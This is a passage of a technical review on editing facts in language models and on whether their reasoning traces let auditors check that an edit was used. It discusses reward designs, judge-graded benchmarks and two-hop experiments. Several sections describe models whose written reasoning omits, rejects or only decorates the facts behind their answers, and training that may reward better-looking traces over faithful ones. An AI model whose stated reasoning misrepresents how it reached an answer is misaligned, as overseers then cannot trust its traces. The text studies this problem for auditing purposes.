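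The second phase is reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's traces and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. If the tags are missing or out of order, the trace scores −1 and the program checks nothing else. Otherwise the score is

R = α · R_process + (1 − α) · R_outcome

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two parts. The outcome score measures the word overlap between the final answer and the correct one. The process score has three components:

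- The hop score checks whether the number of sub-questions matches the number of steps in a reference solution.
- The decomposition score turns the model's sub-questions and the reference sub-questions into vectors and measures how similar they are.
- The sub-answer score is the proportion of sub-answers that are correct.

A trace for the Mathews question gets full marks if it asks the two expected sub-questions and answers "United Kingdom" and "London".

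### What the ablation measured

Wu and colleagues added the parts of the reward one at a time and measured the results on the 3,000-case subset. Each row below includes everything in the rows above it, and each figure is an average over the three distractor levels.

| Training | Correct final answers | Correct format | Right number of steps | Correct sub-answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples only | 81.90% | 84.93% | 21.13% | 14.13% |
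| + outcome score | 94.72% | 73.50% | 19.00% | 16.33% |
| + format check | 95.56% | 99.77% | 39.83% | 29.67% |
| + hop score | 95.43% | 99.97% | 90.17% | 78.23% |
| + sub-answer score | 95.64% | 99.98% | 94.67% | 87.30% |
| + decomposition score | 95.48% | 100.00% | 94.93% | 87.17% |

Wu and colleagues call the outcome-only reward a "deceptive trap" that improves answers while the reasoning collapses, but the first two rows show little collapse. Only 21.13% of traces had the right number of steps before reinforcement learning began, and that figure fell by about two points. The share of correct sub-answers rose slightly, while format clearly deteriorated.

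Format may also explain part of the gap between the outcome-only model and the final one. With the outcome score alone, 26.5% of outputs broke the format, and a program that looks for tagged steps may have marked sound reasoning in them as wrong. But even if all of those outputs had the right number of steps and the program missed every one, the total would be only 45.5%, less than half the final figure. The third row is stronger evidence that the gap is real, because almost every trace there has the correct format but only 39.83% have the expected number of steps.

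It is less clear that the remaining traces contain bad reasoning. Adding the hop score, which rewards only the number of steps, raised correct sub-answers from 29.67% to 78.23%, while correct final answers stayed at about 95%. Before that, the model had probably been merging steps or dividing questions differently, so its sub-answers didn't match the reference. A reward for the number of steps is unlikely to have taught it thousands of intermediate facts.

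Merged steps still matter to an auditor, because a trace could pose the whole Mathews question as a single sub-question and correctly answer "London" without mentioning the edit. By requiring a second step, the hop score encourages the model to write down the United Kingdom. This helps with the first audit condition, that the trace mentions a fact if the model used it. This is the best argument for the process reward, though measuring the benefit would require checking the edited hops alone.

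Another possible explanation for the high match with the reference is that Reason-KE++ learned the benchmark's usual chains during training and supplied links that the questions didn't mention. It matched the expected number of steps so often that it must have done so even in most of the 672 cases that Zhong, Lu and colleagues found to be incomplete.

Answer scores and step scores are poor substitutes for each other. Between the outcome-only model and the final one, which used the full process reward, the share of traces with the expected number of steps rose by 76 points, while the share of correct answers rose by less than one. *MIRAGE* (2026), which retrieves documents at each reasoning step, improved final answers more than individual steps. With GPT-3.5 and one edited case at a time, it beat the older PokeMQA method by 7.13 points on final answers but by only 1.09 points on the accuracy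 of individual hops.

### Better evidence or better-looking text

The Reason-KE++ reward depends only on what the model writes. A model that derives its answer from its stated steps gets the same score as one that chooses the answer first and then writes identical steps. The training might still strengthen the link between steps and answer, because a model that has just written "United Kingdom" can use those words when it produces the capital. The ablation can't show whether this happened. Testing it would require altering or removing a stated step and checking whether the answer changes.

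Research on other tasks gives reasons for caution. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images. Rewarding accuracy alone often made their reasoning less consistent with their answers. The paper then tested a reward given only when the answer was correct and the reasoning supported it. This helped preserve consistency, but training collapsed onto shortcuts, and the models did not learn to tell valid reasoning from invalid reasoning.

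The alternative is to reward the results of an intervention. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, sampled several traces for each question and scored them with a faithfulness test. They then trained the model on the highest-scoring traces, in some runs contrasting them with the lowest-scoring ones. Some tests altered the written reasoning, for example by inserting a mistake or cutting it short. Another made the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and checked whether its answer changed.

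Training on the unlearning test also improved scores on the other tests in 47 of 55 comparisons, while training on one test that altered the text improved scores on another such test in only 96 of 144. The unlearning test therefore seems the better target, perhaps because it checks whether the answer depends on knowledge in the model's weights. One of the three models was Qwen2.5-7B, the main model behind Reason-KE++, but the questions were about science and logic and involved no edited facts. Scores on the unlearning test itself rose by only about 0.03 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

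*Why2Speak* (2026) rewarded a model when disturbing its reasoning changed its decision, but found no measurable improvement in faithfulness. One possible explanation, according to the paper, is that a model can raise this reward by relying on having some reasoning text, whatever the text contains. With edited facts, such a reward could favour a model that needs to write something before it answers but doesn't need that text to include the edited fact.

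### CoT2Edit and training on background stories

CoT2Edit, by Fu and colleagues, rewards only the final answer and the format, so it resembles the setup in the third row of the ablation above, where most traces lacked the expected steps. Fu and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of the steps, so nobody knows whether CoT2Edit has the same problem. After each round of training, they add the model's own high-scoring outputs to the data for the next round, and these can include chains with a wrong step and a correct answer. As with MeLLo, though, an auditor can find the candidate edit in the retrieval record.

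*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) puts the new facts into the weights instead. Gemini 3 writes a story for each fact, usually a news article, and the model being edited generates multi-hop questions that depend on the fact. A teacher copy of the model answers these questions with the story in its prompt. A student copy learns to reproduce the teacher's output, usually without seeing the story. The student can learn from the teacher's answers alone or from its reasoning as well.

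In this experiment, after answer-only training, Qwen3-32B correctly answered 89.0% of MQuAKE's multi-hop questions when it replied directly, but only 43.6% when it reasoned first. After training on the teacher's reasoning, it scored 83.0% when it reasoned first. The written reasoning could therefore change the answer, and after answer-only training it often changed it for the worse.

In one failure, the edit made Swedish the official language of Japan, and the question asked for the official language of the country where the author of *Naruto* is a citizen. The answer-only model recalled the edit and concluded that the answer should be Swedish. It then wrote that the real official language is Japanese, and answered Japanese. An auditor who searched for mentions of the edit would find one here, although the model had rejected the edit before it answered.

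The teacher's reasoning text can also affect whether the student uses an edit, as well as how it describes the edit. When Gao and colleagues replaced the stories with one-sentence facts, the teacher often wrote that a fact was probably fictional but that the prompt had to be followed. A student trained on such reasoning scored 4.0% on the same multi-hop questions, compared with 83.0% for the one trained with stories.

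Training on stories also leaves traces that weight edits normally don't. When asked about the main job of the creator of *Doctor Faustus*, one edited model cited a *Globe and Mail* article that credits Shakespeare with the play and a *Wall Street Journal* article that calls him a businessman. It described both as "provided", although the prompt contained neither. The newspapers and dates could help an auditor find the training stories, and through them the edits.

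Some of these references lead to the wrong edit. In another example, the model was asked who leads the home country of the band The Fireballs. It correctly placed the band in the United States, then recalled a story about Luis Alejandro Castillo becoming president of the Dominican Republic, changed the band's country to match, and answered "Castillo". The trace shows where the reasoning went wrong, but the answer alone would have identified the edit, because Gao and colleagues had invented the new leaders in this dataset and the model could have learned of Castillo's presidency only from its edits.

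## TRACK and ReasonEdit-Bench: grading the trace as well as the answer

A program can grade a Reason-KE++ trace because the model puts each sub-answer between tags. Most models write ordinary prose, which is harder for a program to check, so two 2026 benchmarks use a second language model to judge the trace. TRACK tests text models on questions for which they lack some of the facts. ReasonEdit-Bench tests models that reason about images, and many of its edits contradict the picture.

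### How TRACK works

In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) built TRACK from 500 questions about Wikidata facts, 500 programming tasks and 500 mathematics problems. The Wikidata questions chain two to six facts that were current in September 2025 and, unlike the Mathews edit, are true. One example asks where the spouse of the current British prime minister was born, which is difficult for a model that still names Rishi Sunak as prime minister.

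Feng and colleagues first probe the model by asking about each required fact ten times, and they count the fact as known if the correct answer is the most frequent response. They then pose the full question twice, once alone and once followed by the facts the model lacks and a request to update its knowledge. The second version is an in-context edit, although the model may have no firm old belief to replace. The probe tells the model to make an educated guess, so a wrong response may be only a guess.

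Each attempt receives three scores:

- **Answer Pass (AP)** records whether the final answer is correct.
- **Full Knowledge Entailment (FKE)** records whether the reasoning entails every fact the question requires, including facts the model already knew.
- **Holistic Pass (HP)** requires both.

FKE is true when the written reasoning and the answer together entail every required fact, and HP is true when both AP and FKE are true. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, judges the entailment one fact at a time. It uses the reasoning's final position, so a model that begins with Sunak and then corrects itself to Keir Starmer still passes. If a single fact is missing, the whole trace fails. This is demanding for Wikidata questions, which need four facts on average.

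To pass FKE, a trace for the Mathews question would have to include both his British citizenship and the fact that London is the capital of the United Kingdom. Only his citizenship is an edit, so a model can include every edit in its trace and still fail FKE by leaving out a fact it had before the edits.

### Correct answers without the required facts

The table gives results on the Wikidata questions when the prompt contains only the facts that the question needs and the model lacks. Most margins of error are two to four points.

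| Model | Missing facts | AP | FKE | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 11B | withheld | 32.6% | 12.9% | 12.5% |
| Llama-3.2 11B | in prompt | 34.0% | 13.2% | 13.1% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | withheld | 17.1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Qwen-3 1.7B | in prompt | 90.9% | 87.2% | 83.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | in prompt | 93.7% | 71.5% | 70.8% |
| o4-mini (thinking) | in prompt | 93.8% | 79.9% | 79.6% |

About 60% of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that lacked at least one required fact. For o4-mini, a reasoning model from April 2025, the share was about 15%. Grading only the answers would have given all of these responses full credit.

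Supplying the facts barely changed Llama's scores, while the much smaller Qwen-3 1.7B went from 17.1% correct to 90.9%. Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to Llama's inability to integrate new facts. But the smaller Llama models hardly improved either, and a fault in how the Llama family received or parsed the prompt would produce the same pattern. I hesitate to treat 13.2% as typical of models this size.

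Feng and colleagues suggest that when a model reaches the right answer without the right facts, it has often used an outdated fact that happens to give the same answer. For instance, a model might name a former president instead of the current one and still give the correct birthplace for the president's spouse, because both spouses were born in the same city. The same would happen with the Mathews edit if the question asked for the main language of his country. The model would answer English whether it ignored the edit and took his country to be the United States or applied the edit and took it to be the United Kingdom.

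Feng and colleagues do not count these coincidences, but their results without the missing facts give a rough idea of how common they are. GPT-4.1-mini lacked at least one fact for 363 of the 500 questions. Without being given the missing facts, it still answered 35.4% of these 363 correctly, although only 7.3% of its traces contained every required fact. So on more than a quarter of these questions, it reached the right answer through a chain with an error or a gap. Some of these cases may be due to lucky guesses or skipped steps rather than outdated facts.

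Such questions are a problem for the withdrawal test because the answer is the same with or without the edit, so the trace may be the only evidence available. If the model writes that Mathews was American and answers "English", the trace shows that the edit failed. But the model could also copy the British citizenship from the prompt and still answer from its older association, in which case a reader learns nothing from the trace.

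*GRACE* (Pham, Le and Luu, 2026) found a similar mismatch when people labelled individual steps. The models reasoned over supplied passages, and a step failed if the passages neither stated nor implied its claim. Of the traces with at least one failed step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer. This rate applies to difficult cases, because Pham and colleagues chose traces on which their judge models had disagreed.

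TRACK's programming tasks show the opposite mismatch. The judge treats the model's program as its reasoning and checks that the program makes a valid call to every required library function. With the missing facts supplied, 77.0% of o4-mini's programs met this test, but only 40.6% also counted as correct solutions. Nearly half of the programs with valid calls failed for some other reason. As with the Volkswagen Caddy question, a separate grade for the facts helps a reader look for the error elsewhere.

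The programming scores are weaker evidence about edits than they appear, because o4-mini already knew every function it needed in 381 of the 500 tasks. On the other 119, it scored 73.5% for valid calls and 45.0% for both, so the gap remains. Programs also differ from ordinary traces because a computer can execute them. A function call usually affects the program's result, whereas a sentence about Mathews's citizenship may not affect the answer. However, TRACK did not rely fully on execution. Feng and colleagues had trouble setting up the test environments and used GPT-5-mini to judge whether programs would pass.

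### Which text the judge read

Qwen-3 can answer with or without separate thinking text. When Feng and colleagues turned thinking on for the 1.7-billion-parameter version, its accuracy on Wikidata fell from 90.9% to 51.2%, and its entailment score fell from 87.2% to 6.2%. Taken at face value, the 45-point gap between accuracy and entailment with thinking on would mean that the model's written reasoning usually leaves out the facts it relies on.

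That reading depends on which text the judge received. According to the paper's appendix, the judge received the model's reasoning steps and final answer. The prompt, which was the same for the thinking runs, asked for numbered steps ending in "The answer is". But a thinking model produces both thinking text and answer text, and the appendix does not specify which of them supplied the "reasoning steps". If the judge read only the answer text, a model that worked everything out in its thinking text and then replied briefly would fail.

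The mathematics results suggest that something like this happened. With thinking on, the same small model's correct answers rose from 57.6% to 75.6%, while its entailment score fell from 66.8% to 19.3%. A model is unlikely to solve more problems while carrying out so few of the steps, so the missing steps were probably in text that the judge did not read. A limit of 8,192 tokens per output may also have cut off some runs before the model replied, which would help explain the drop in correct Wikidata answers.

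With thinking on, the 8-billion-parameter version did not collapse in this way, scoring 93.7% for Wikidata answers and 74.3% for entailment. The 51.2% and 6.2% scores are therefore weak evidence about whether thinking models mention the facts they use, but much better evidence that a grader needs to record which text it graded.

The question is easier to answer for o4-mini, because OpenAI does not release that model's raw thinking text. The 79.9% must describe what the model wrote for the user, or at most a summary of its thinking. An operator who stores such replies keeps an account the model wrote after doing most of its work. Like EditCoT's first draft, that account may justify an answer the model had already chosen.

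### Adding irrelevant facts

An operator who puts many edits in the prompt needs the model to find the relevant ones. Feng and colleagues tested whether a model can do this by pooling the missing facts from 10, 100 or all 500 questions and giving it the whole pool each time. The table shows the share of Wikidata questions for which the model answered correctly and included every required fact in its reasoning.

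| Model | 1 question's facts | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 1.7B | 83.6% | 59.3% | 46.7% | 22.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 77.7% | 62.3% | 57.0% | 51.5% |
| Qwen-3 8B (thinking) | 73.6% | 45.6% | 24.9% | 11.2% |
| Qwen-3 8B with MeLLo | 10.6% | 11.5% | 24.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.8% | 69.8% | 71.4% | 70.8% |
| o4-mini (thinking) | 79.6% | 80.3% | 77.5% | 78.2% |

As the pool grew, the small Qwen models lost much of their score, while the OpenAI models hardly changed. The comparison slightly favours the OpenAI models, because they lacked fewer facts and so had a smaller pool to search. Their results still suggest that an operator could put a fairly long edit log in a capable model's prompt with little loss in score. MeLLo, which looks up one edit for each sub-question, improved but never reached half the score that Qwen-3 8B got by reading the whole pool.

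These figures combine answers with entailment, so a fall could mean that a model chose the wrong fact or that it stopped writing its facts down. Feng and colleagues examined the traces from the ordinary prompt, with no thinking and no distractors. They called the first required fact that the reasoning did not entail a "direct failure" and any later fact that was also missing "error propagation". Across the three subjects, direct failures made up 7.9% to 14.6% of all facts and error propagation 7.6% to 32.2%. These labels depend only on the order of the facts. A wrong first hop does tend to make the second wrong too, but a later fact could also be missing for an unrelated reason.

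Fine-tuning the models on the missing facts helped little. Qwen-3 8B's entailment score on the Wikidata questions went from 10.5% to 10.3%. When Feng and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter version on facts pooled from 100 or more questions, its combined Wikidata score fell to zero. They do not describe those outputs, but research on image models suggests that the training may have damaged the trace itself.

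### ReasonEdit-Bench and the gap between two metrics

*CRANE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies edits to models that take an image and a question together. In one example, the image shows the Central Library of UNAM, a university in Mexico City, and the edit relabels it as Brasenose College, Oxford. The paper's benchmark, ReasonEdit-Bench, is a cleaned version of an earlier collection of such edits. It has 1,623 "normal" samples, where the image is compatible with the edit, and 1,070 "conflict" samples, where the image plainly contradicts it. For example, a film poster that shows the original title is a conflict sample if the edit gives the film another title.

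Researchers usually score these edits by teacher forcing. They feed the new answer into the model piece by piece and check whether it predicts each next piece. After "Brasenose", the word "College" is easy to predict, and the model never writes any reasoning of its own.

Huang and colleagues instead let the model write freely and have Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, judge the result. They define several scores:

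- **Grounded Success** requires the answer to match the edit and the trace to base that answer explicitly on the edited fact.
- **Edit Independence** applies to questions that an edit should not affect. It requires both the trace and the answer to be free of the irrelevant edit.
- **Intermediate Entity Used** applies to multi-hop questions. It requires the trace to carry the edited entity through as an intermediate step. A companion score records how often the model falls back on what it sees in the picture.

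For the Mathews edit, Grounded Success on a question about his citizenship would require the model to answer "United Kingdom" and cite the edit in its trace. Edit Independence would require the model to still treat his teammate Aaron as American. Intermediate Entity Used would require the trace to use the United Kingdom as a step in finding a capital.

Six editing methods achieved near-perfect teacher-forcing scores on 200 samples with Vision-R1, an open 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about images. Their Grounded Success scores were 5.5 to 99 points lower. The gap was smallest on normal samples for in-context editing and largest on conflict samples for WISE, which trains a side copy of some of the weights.

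Huang and colleagues say that detecting these failures requires a judge to read the reasoning, but the comparison changes two things, because Grounded Success both lets the model write freely and grades the trace. In the library example, Vision-R1's final answer followed the picture, so a test that let it write freely and checked only the answer would also have caught the failure. To measure what grading the trace adds, we would need to know how many freely written answers were correct but did not refer to the edit, and the paper does not report that number.

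The gap was under 23 points for LLaVA-1.5, an older model that answers without reasoning. This comparison is loose because Grounded Success can measure little more than the answer when a model writes no trace.

### Edits that the model states and then rejects

In the library example, Vision-R1's trace correctly identified the UNAM building and explicitly rejected the edit. Huang and colleagues call this "Cognitive Dissonance". They say the model usually describes the image, writes that the edit contradicts it, and then follows the image rather than the edit.

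A search for mentions of the edit would count this trace as a hit, as it would the trace in which the model recalled Japan's new official language and then answered "Japanese". Unlike a word search, a judge who reads the whole trace can record that the model rejected the edit. That record is useful to an operator because it shows that the edit reached the model but the model did not apply it.

This trace scores zero on Grounded Success because it does not adhere to the edit. But it may well be faithful, like the trace in which the model wrote down its old facts about Mathews and answered "Washington".

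Models often rejected an edit that disagreed with the image. With the edit in the prompt and a new photograph of the same subject, Vision-R1's Grounded Success was 57.2% on normal samples and 10.8% on conflict samples. LLaVA-1.5 scored 99.7% and 92.3%. Huang and colleagues conclude that only models that can reason against an edit have this problem. But Qwen2.5-VL, which has no built-in reasoning mode, scored only 23.7% and 6.1%. How well a model recognises what is in a picture may matter as much as whether it writes a trace.

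The wording of the question also mattered. In one version of the test, the supplied edit was a two-sentence description of the new subject. On conflict samples, Vision-R1 scored 21.6% when the question asked what the subject was and 74.7% when it asked about a detail in the description. Huang and colleagues point out that a model can answer the second kind by copying from the prompt. Grounded Success cannot distinguish a copied detail from one the model reached by reasoning.

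### Weight edits that destroy the trace format

Vision-R1 normally puts its thinking and its answer in separate tags. Huang and colleagues applied one edit at a time, resetting the model between edits, and counted the outputs that kept this format. They also counted broken outputs, which contained garbled text or endless repetition.

| Method | What it changes | Valid format | Broken output |
|---|---|---|---|
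| Fine-tuning | Weights | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| LoRA | Small added weights | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| WISE | A side copy of some weights | 0.0% | 68.0% |
| GRACE | Internal activations, when a query matches a stored one | 0.5% | 7.5% |
| LiveEdit | Internal activations, through adapters | 53.9% | 1.5% |
| IKE | The prompt only | 85.5% | 0.0% |

(This GRACE is an editing method, unrelated to the benchmark by Pham and colleagues.)

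A single weight edit removed the format from every output. An operator who edits a reasoning model this way could lose the audit record for all later questions, including those unrelated to the edit. None of the three audit conditions can hold without a trace.

It is less certain that the reasoning itself disappeared. Vision-R1 produced no correctly formatted outputs after either method, yet its Grounded Success on normal samples with a new photograph was 68.7% after fine-tuning and 73.4% after LoRA. That score is supposed to require a trace that cites the edit. Perhaps the model kept reasoning without its tags, and the judge accepted the untagged text. Or the judge may have passed bare answers, in which case Grounded Success is more lenient in practice than its definition. An operator could easily work around missing tags but not missing reasoning, and the paper does not establish which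 happened.

Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse to edits producing activations in later layers that did not occur when the model was trained to use the format. They do not test this. A simpler explanation, at least for fine-tuning and LoRA, is that editors usually train the model to give the new answer straight after the question, which also teaches it to skip the trace.

In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) suggest why a small weight edit might do wide damage in text models. A model's internal activations vary widely along some directions and hardly at all along others. If an edit shifts the activations by c along a direction whose normal spread is s, the relative change is c/s, which can be huge where s is tiny, even if c is small. In one late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the spread along the widest direction was over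 100 million times the spread along the narrowest. Ren and colleagues found that a single edit often changed the activations by more than their normal spread in many directions.

They note that a fragile direction need not be an important one, so the analysis does not show that these directions control how a model reasons or formats its output. Their broader tests are more direct evidence of harm. Parameter-editing methods consistently damaged the models' core abilities, and a simple retrieval method did better under every condition they tried.

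Even when an edited model still produces a reasoning trace, the trace may not help it answer correctly. Gao and colleagues found that text models edited with ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit struggled with reasoning questions, particularly when they wrote out their steps.

### CRANE's remedy

Huang and colleagues' method, also called CRANE, keeps edits in a store instead of changing the model's weights for each fact. For each question, it retrieves the closest matching edit and puts it in the prompt. Beforehand, they train Qwen2.5-VL once to work with retrieved edits. They first train it on 6,000 worked examples by Gemini, which show how to cite a relevant edit, override a contradictory image and ignore an irrelevant edit. They then use reinforcement learning, with rewards for the answer, the format and the expected kind of reasoning. On conflict samples, the reasoning must refer to the edit and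 include a word such as "however" to get full marks.

CRANE achieved 90.5% Grounded Success on normal samples and 96.9% on conflict samples, and almost every output had a valid format. In the ablation, the version trained only on worked examples also scored 96.9% on conflict samples, which contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that the high score came from the reward for overriding images. Reinforcement learning mainly helped the model ignore irrelevant edits, raising Edit Independence on image questions from 50.1% to 68.1%. Some of the remaining failures began with the retrieval program, which supplied an irrelevant edit for 18.5% of these questions.

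On multi-hop conflict samples, 96.9% of CRANE's traces included the edited entity as an intermediate step, but only 40.8% of its final answers were correct. So on more than half of the questions, the model wrote the right bridge entity and still gave a wrong answer. It may have lacked the next fact, as Reason-KE did when it put NASA's headquarters in Houston. Or it may have learned from its training examples to write the edited entity, while its answer came from somewhere else. A judge who sees only the text would have to examine each wrong answer to guess which explanation applies.

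### Mention, adherence and use

A judge model can determine whether a trace states an edit, whether the model that wrote the trace accepts or rejects the edit, and whether the later steps agree with it. It can therefore estimate M(e, q), the part of the audit argument that concerns mention, and measure adherence fairly well.

Some of the metric names imply more than the metrics measure. "Intermediate Entity Used" records only that an entity appears as a step in the text. The project page for *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation* also describes entailed facts as "used correctly". But reading a single trace cannot establish U(e, q), whether the model used the edit. The model that had memorised "London" for the Mathews question and copied his citizenship from the prompt would pass Intermediate Entity Used. If it also named London as the capital of the United Kingdom, it would pass every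 TRACK score.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) makes the same point about hints, suggested answers that researchers put in a prompt. A model may repeat a hint word for word and still base its answer on independent reasoning. The paper's judge therefore looks for an explicit statement that the hint influenced the answer. This tests the model's report more strictly, but the report could still be wrong.

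TRACK contains part of the experiment needed to measure use, because every model answers each question with and without its missing facts. Qwen-3 1.7B lacked at least one fact for 498 questions. It answered 16.7% of these questions correctly without the missing facts and 90.7% with them, so the supplied facts must have changed most of those answers. Feng and colleagues do not link these changes to individual traces. Doing so would let them compare how often the model mentioned the supplied facts when its answer changed and when it stayed the same. Even this comparison would treat a question's missing facts as one group, so it would not show which of them mattered.

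### How far anyone has checked the judges

Both teams had people check their datasets, but neither reports a human check of its trace judge. For TRACK, a doctoral student reviewed a sample of the labels that models had given for whether facts were true and necessary. The two labelling models rated 88.0% of the sampled items as necessary on average, so a few entailment failures may come from traces that skipped an unnecessary step. For ReasonEdit-Bench, people reviewed 5% of the output from each stage of data preparation and agreed with Gemini more than 95% of the time. Gemini models also wrote the worked examples used to train CRANE, and the judge may favour traces in a familiar style.

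*C2-Faith* (2026) reports that earlier research had shown that models write unfaithful reasoning but had not provided a benchmark for whether a judge model can detect it. Studies of other judges suggest that their reliability depends on the question they are asked. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* reports that people agreed strongly with one another, and with a Qwen judge, about whether an answer matched its own trace. In a study by Pham and colleagues, pairs of annotators labelled whether the supplied passages supported each step. Their agreement was 0.82 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a much larger set, all three judge models agreed on 79.2% of steps.

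Agreement was lower on questions about influence or overall faithfulness. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, the judge matched human labels in 80 of 100 cases. *SpatialChain* (2026) had six people rate the faithfulness of reasoning about images. The judge agreed with a person about as much as two people agreed with each other (0.488 and 0.443, respectively), but agreement between people was low.

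TRACK's entailment question is of the narrower kind, which is encouraging. But FKE requires the judge to accept every fact, so small errors compound. Suppose GPT-5-mini wrongly rejected 5% of the facts that a trace did contain, and that its errors were independent. Traces that contained all four required facts would then score about 81% (0.95⁴), close to o4-mini's 79.9%. If the judge instead accepted facts that were missing, scores would be too high. Having people label a few hundred pairs of traces and facts would show how large each error is.

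## When the written step is necessary: experiments on two-hop questions

A judge can confirm that a trace names the United Kingdom, but not that the model needed to write that step to answer "London". For some questions, an operator can test this by making the model answer without a trace. Suppose the edited model can state Mathews's new citizenship and the British capital, but fails when it has to name the capital of his country immediately. If it answers "London" after writing a first step, it needed the written step to get the answer.

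This is the strongest argument for relying on traces because it doesn't assume that the model describes itself accurately. A model that can only combine two facts by writing down the bridge entity will mention any edit it used to find that entity. If such a model writes "the United Kingdom" and then answers "London", it used the written entity to reach its answer.

The argument weakens as the model gets better at answering without a trace. Let t be the share of questions it answers correctly with a trace and s the share it answers correctly without one. Even if every question it gets right without a trace is one it also gets right with a trace, at least (t − s)/t of the correct traced answers needed some writing. If t is 90%, this minimum is 100% when s is zero but only 50% when s is 45%.

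A model may also need to write some text before it answers without needing to write the bridge entity itself. Extra text gives the model more computation, which can help even if the text is meaningless. The test is therefore most convincing when the trace contains little besides the bridge entity.

### The two-hop curse

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, built a test of this kind from 693 invented trios, each made up of a person, their spouse and the city where the spouse was born. In one trio, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Since the people are fictional, a model cannot have memorised the answers from its original training data.

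The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on the separate facts, with 30 wordings of each question and answer. For 450 trios, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once with a written step and once directly, so the models had plenty of practice at answering directly. The test questions came from the other 243 trios.

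All four models recalled the separate facts, and they answered most of the new two-hop questions correctly when they could write the spouse's name first. Without that step, their accuracy was no better than chance. The two open models also gave the correct city about the same probability as a random city from the other test answers, so their errors weren't near misses. The written step named the spouse and little else, which makes this experiment a nearly ideal case for the argument from necessity.

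Balesni and colleagues named this failure the two-hop curse and tried two ways to fix it. A transformer processes its layers in order, so it can look up Hay's birthplace only after an earlier layer has found Hay. They first trained the marriages into roughly the first dozen layers of Llama and the birthplaces into the next dozen, but the model still failed. They had reason to expect this, because facts stored at random depths would be in the right order about half the time, and the original accuracy was far below 50%. They then trained a middle layer to represent the spouse whenever the model read a two-hop question. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

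### When models did combine facts silently

The same models did better under three other conditions. Llama could combine two invented facts without written reasoning if they had always appeared in the same training document. It could also do so without fine-tuning if both facts were in the prompt, even among facts from ten other trios. Finally, it could combine an invented fact with one it already knew. To test this, Balesni and colleagues taught it facts such as a fictional person's favourite programming language and then asked who created that language. Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions without written reasoning.

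Most edits resemble the programming-language case more than the story of Russ and Hay. The Mathews edit is new, but the model already knows the capital of the United Kingdom. The chance-level result applies to questions that chain two separately trained edits, which will be rarer in most logs. In-context edits are even less likely to require a written step, since the new fact is already in the prompt. The answer-only version of Reason-KE wrote no trace and still scored 92.0% on questions with the edits supplied.

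How often models combine facts silently also depends on the type of bridge entity. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training. The best models still combined facts silently in 80% of cases when the bridge was a country, but in only 5% when it was a year. The bridge in the Mathews question is a country, so the argument that the written step is necessary is weaker for it than for many other questions.

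### Where the second hop reads its bridge

Balesni and colleagues suggested that the difficulty lay in the form of the bridge entity. A model that learns "Russ is married to Hay" learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but it needs "Hay" as an input to find Hay's birthplace. Writing the name down makes it an input, because the model then processes its own text from the first layer.

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested a similar explanation on edited facts by patching, which means copying an internal activation from one run of a model into another. Shi first used unedited models to find where the model uses the bridge entity for the second hop. The prompt described this entity without naming it, as in "the country of citizenship of Eddie Mathews". At the last token of that phrase, Shi replaced one layer's activation with the one the model produces when it processes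 the entity's name in the neutral sentence "This is about [name]".

Across three models, the replacement raised accuracy from 3–6% to 20–26% when Shi made it in the early or middle layers, but it did not help in late layers. Naming the entity in the question gave 22–34%, so the replacement achieved most of the gain from naming it. In another test, Shi blocked later words from drawing on the bridge phrase and found that Qwen2.5-7B had finished drawing information from the phrase by layer 24 of its 28 layers.

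Fine-tuning did not make the new entity readable in the middle layers. It trains the model to output "United Kingdom" at the end of a sentence, which the last layers can do without changing what the middle layers represent. Before the edits, the activation at layer 24 of Qwen2.5 was closer to the new entity than to the old one on 23% of the questions, and fine-tuning raised this to only 38%.

The best evidence that this causes the failure comes from patching the edited models. When Shi inserted the new entity at the bridge phrase and changed nothing else, accuracy on Qwen2.5 rose from 21–28% (depending on the editing method) to 54–55%. Inserting the old entity or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%. The edited models could therefore perform the second hop but were starting it from the wrong entity.

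Research on smaller or more artificial tasks supports this account. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found that lower layers can construct the bridge entity correctly, but upper layers have mainly learned to turn it into an output rather than reason from it. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself was enough for models to combine synthetic facts without writing out the intermediate step.

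### LEGIBLE: writing the entity in a readable form

Shi's editing method, LEGIBLE, adds two terms to ordinary fine-tuning:

L = L_LM + w(L_read + L_keep)

L_LM is the usual loss for predicting the words of the edited fact, and w sets the weight of the new terms. L_read measures how far the bridge phrase is from the entity it should represent:

L_read = ‖h − e‖² / ‖e‖²

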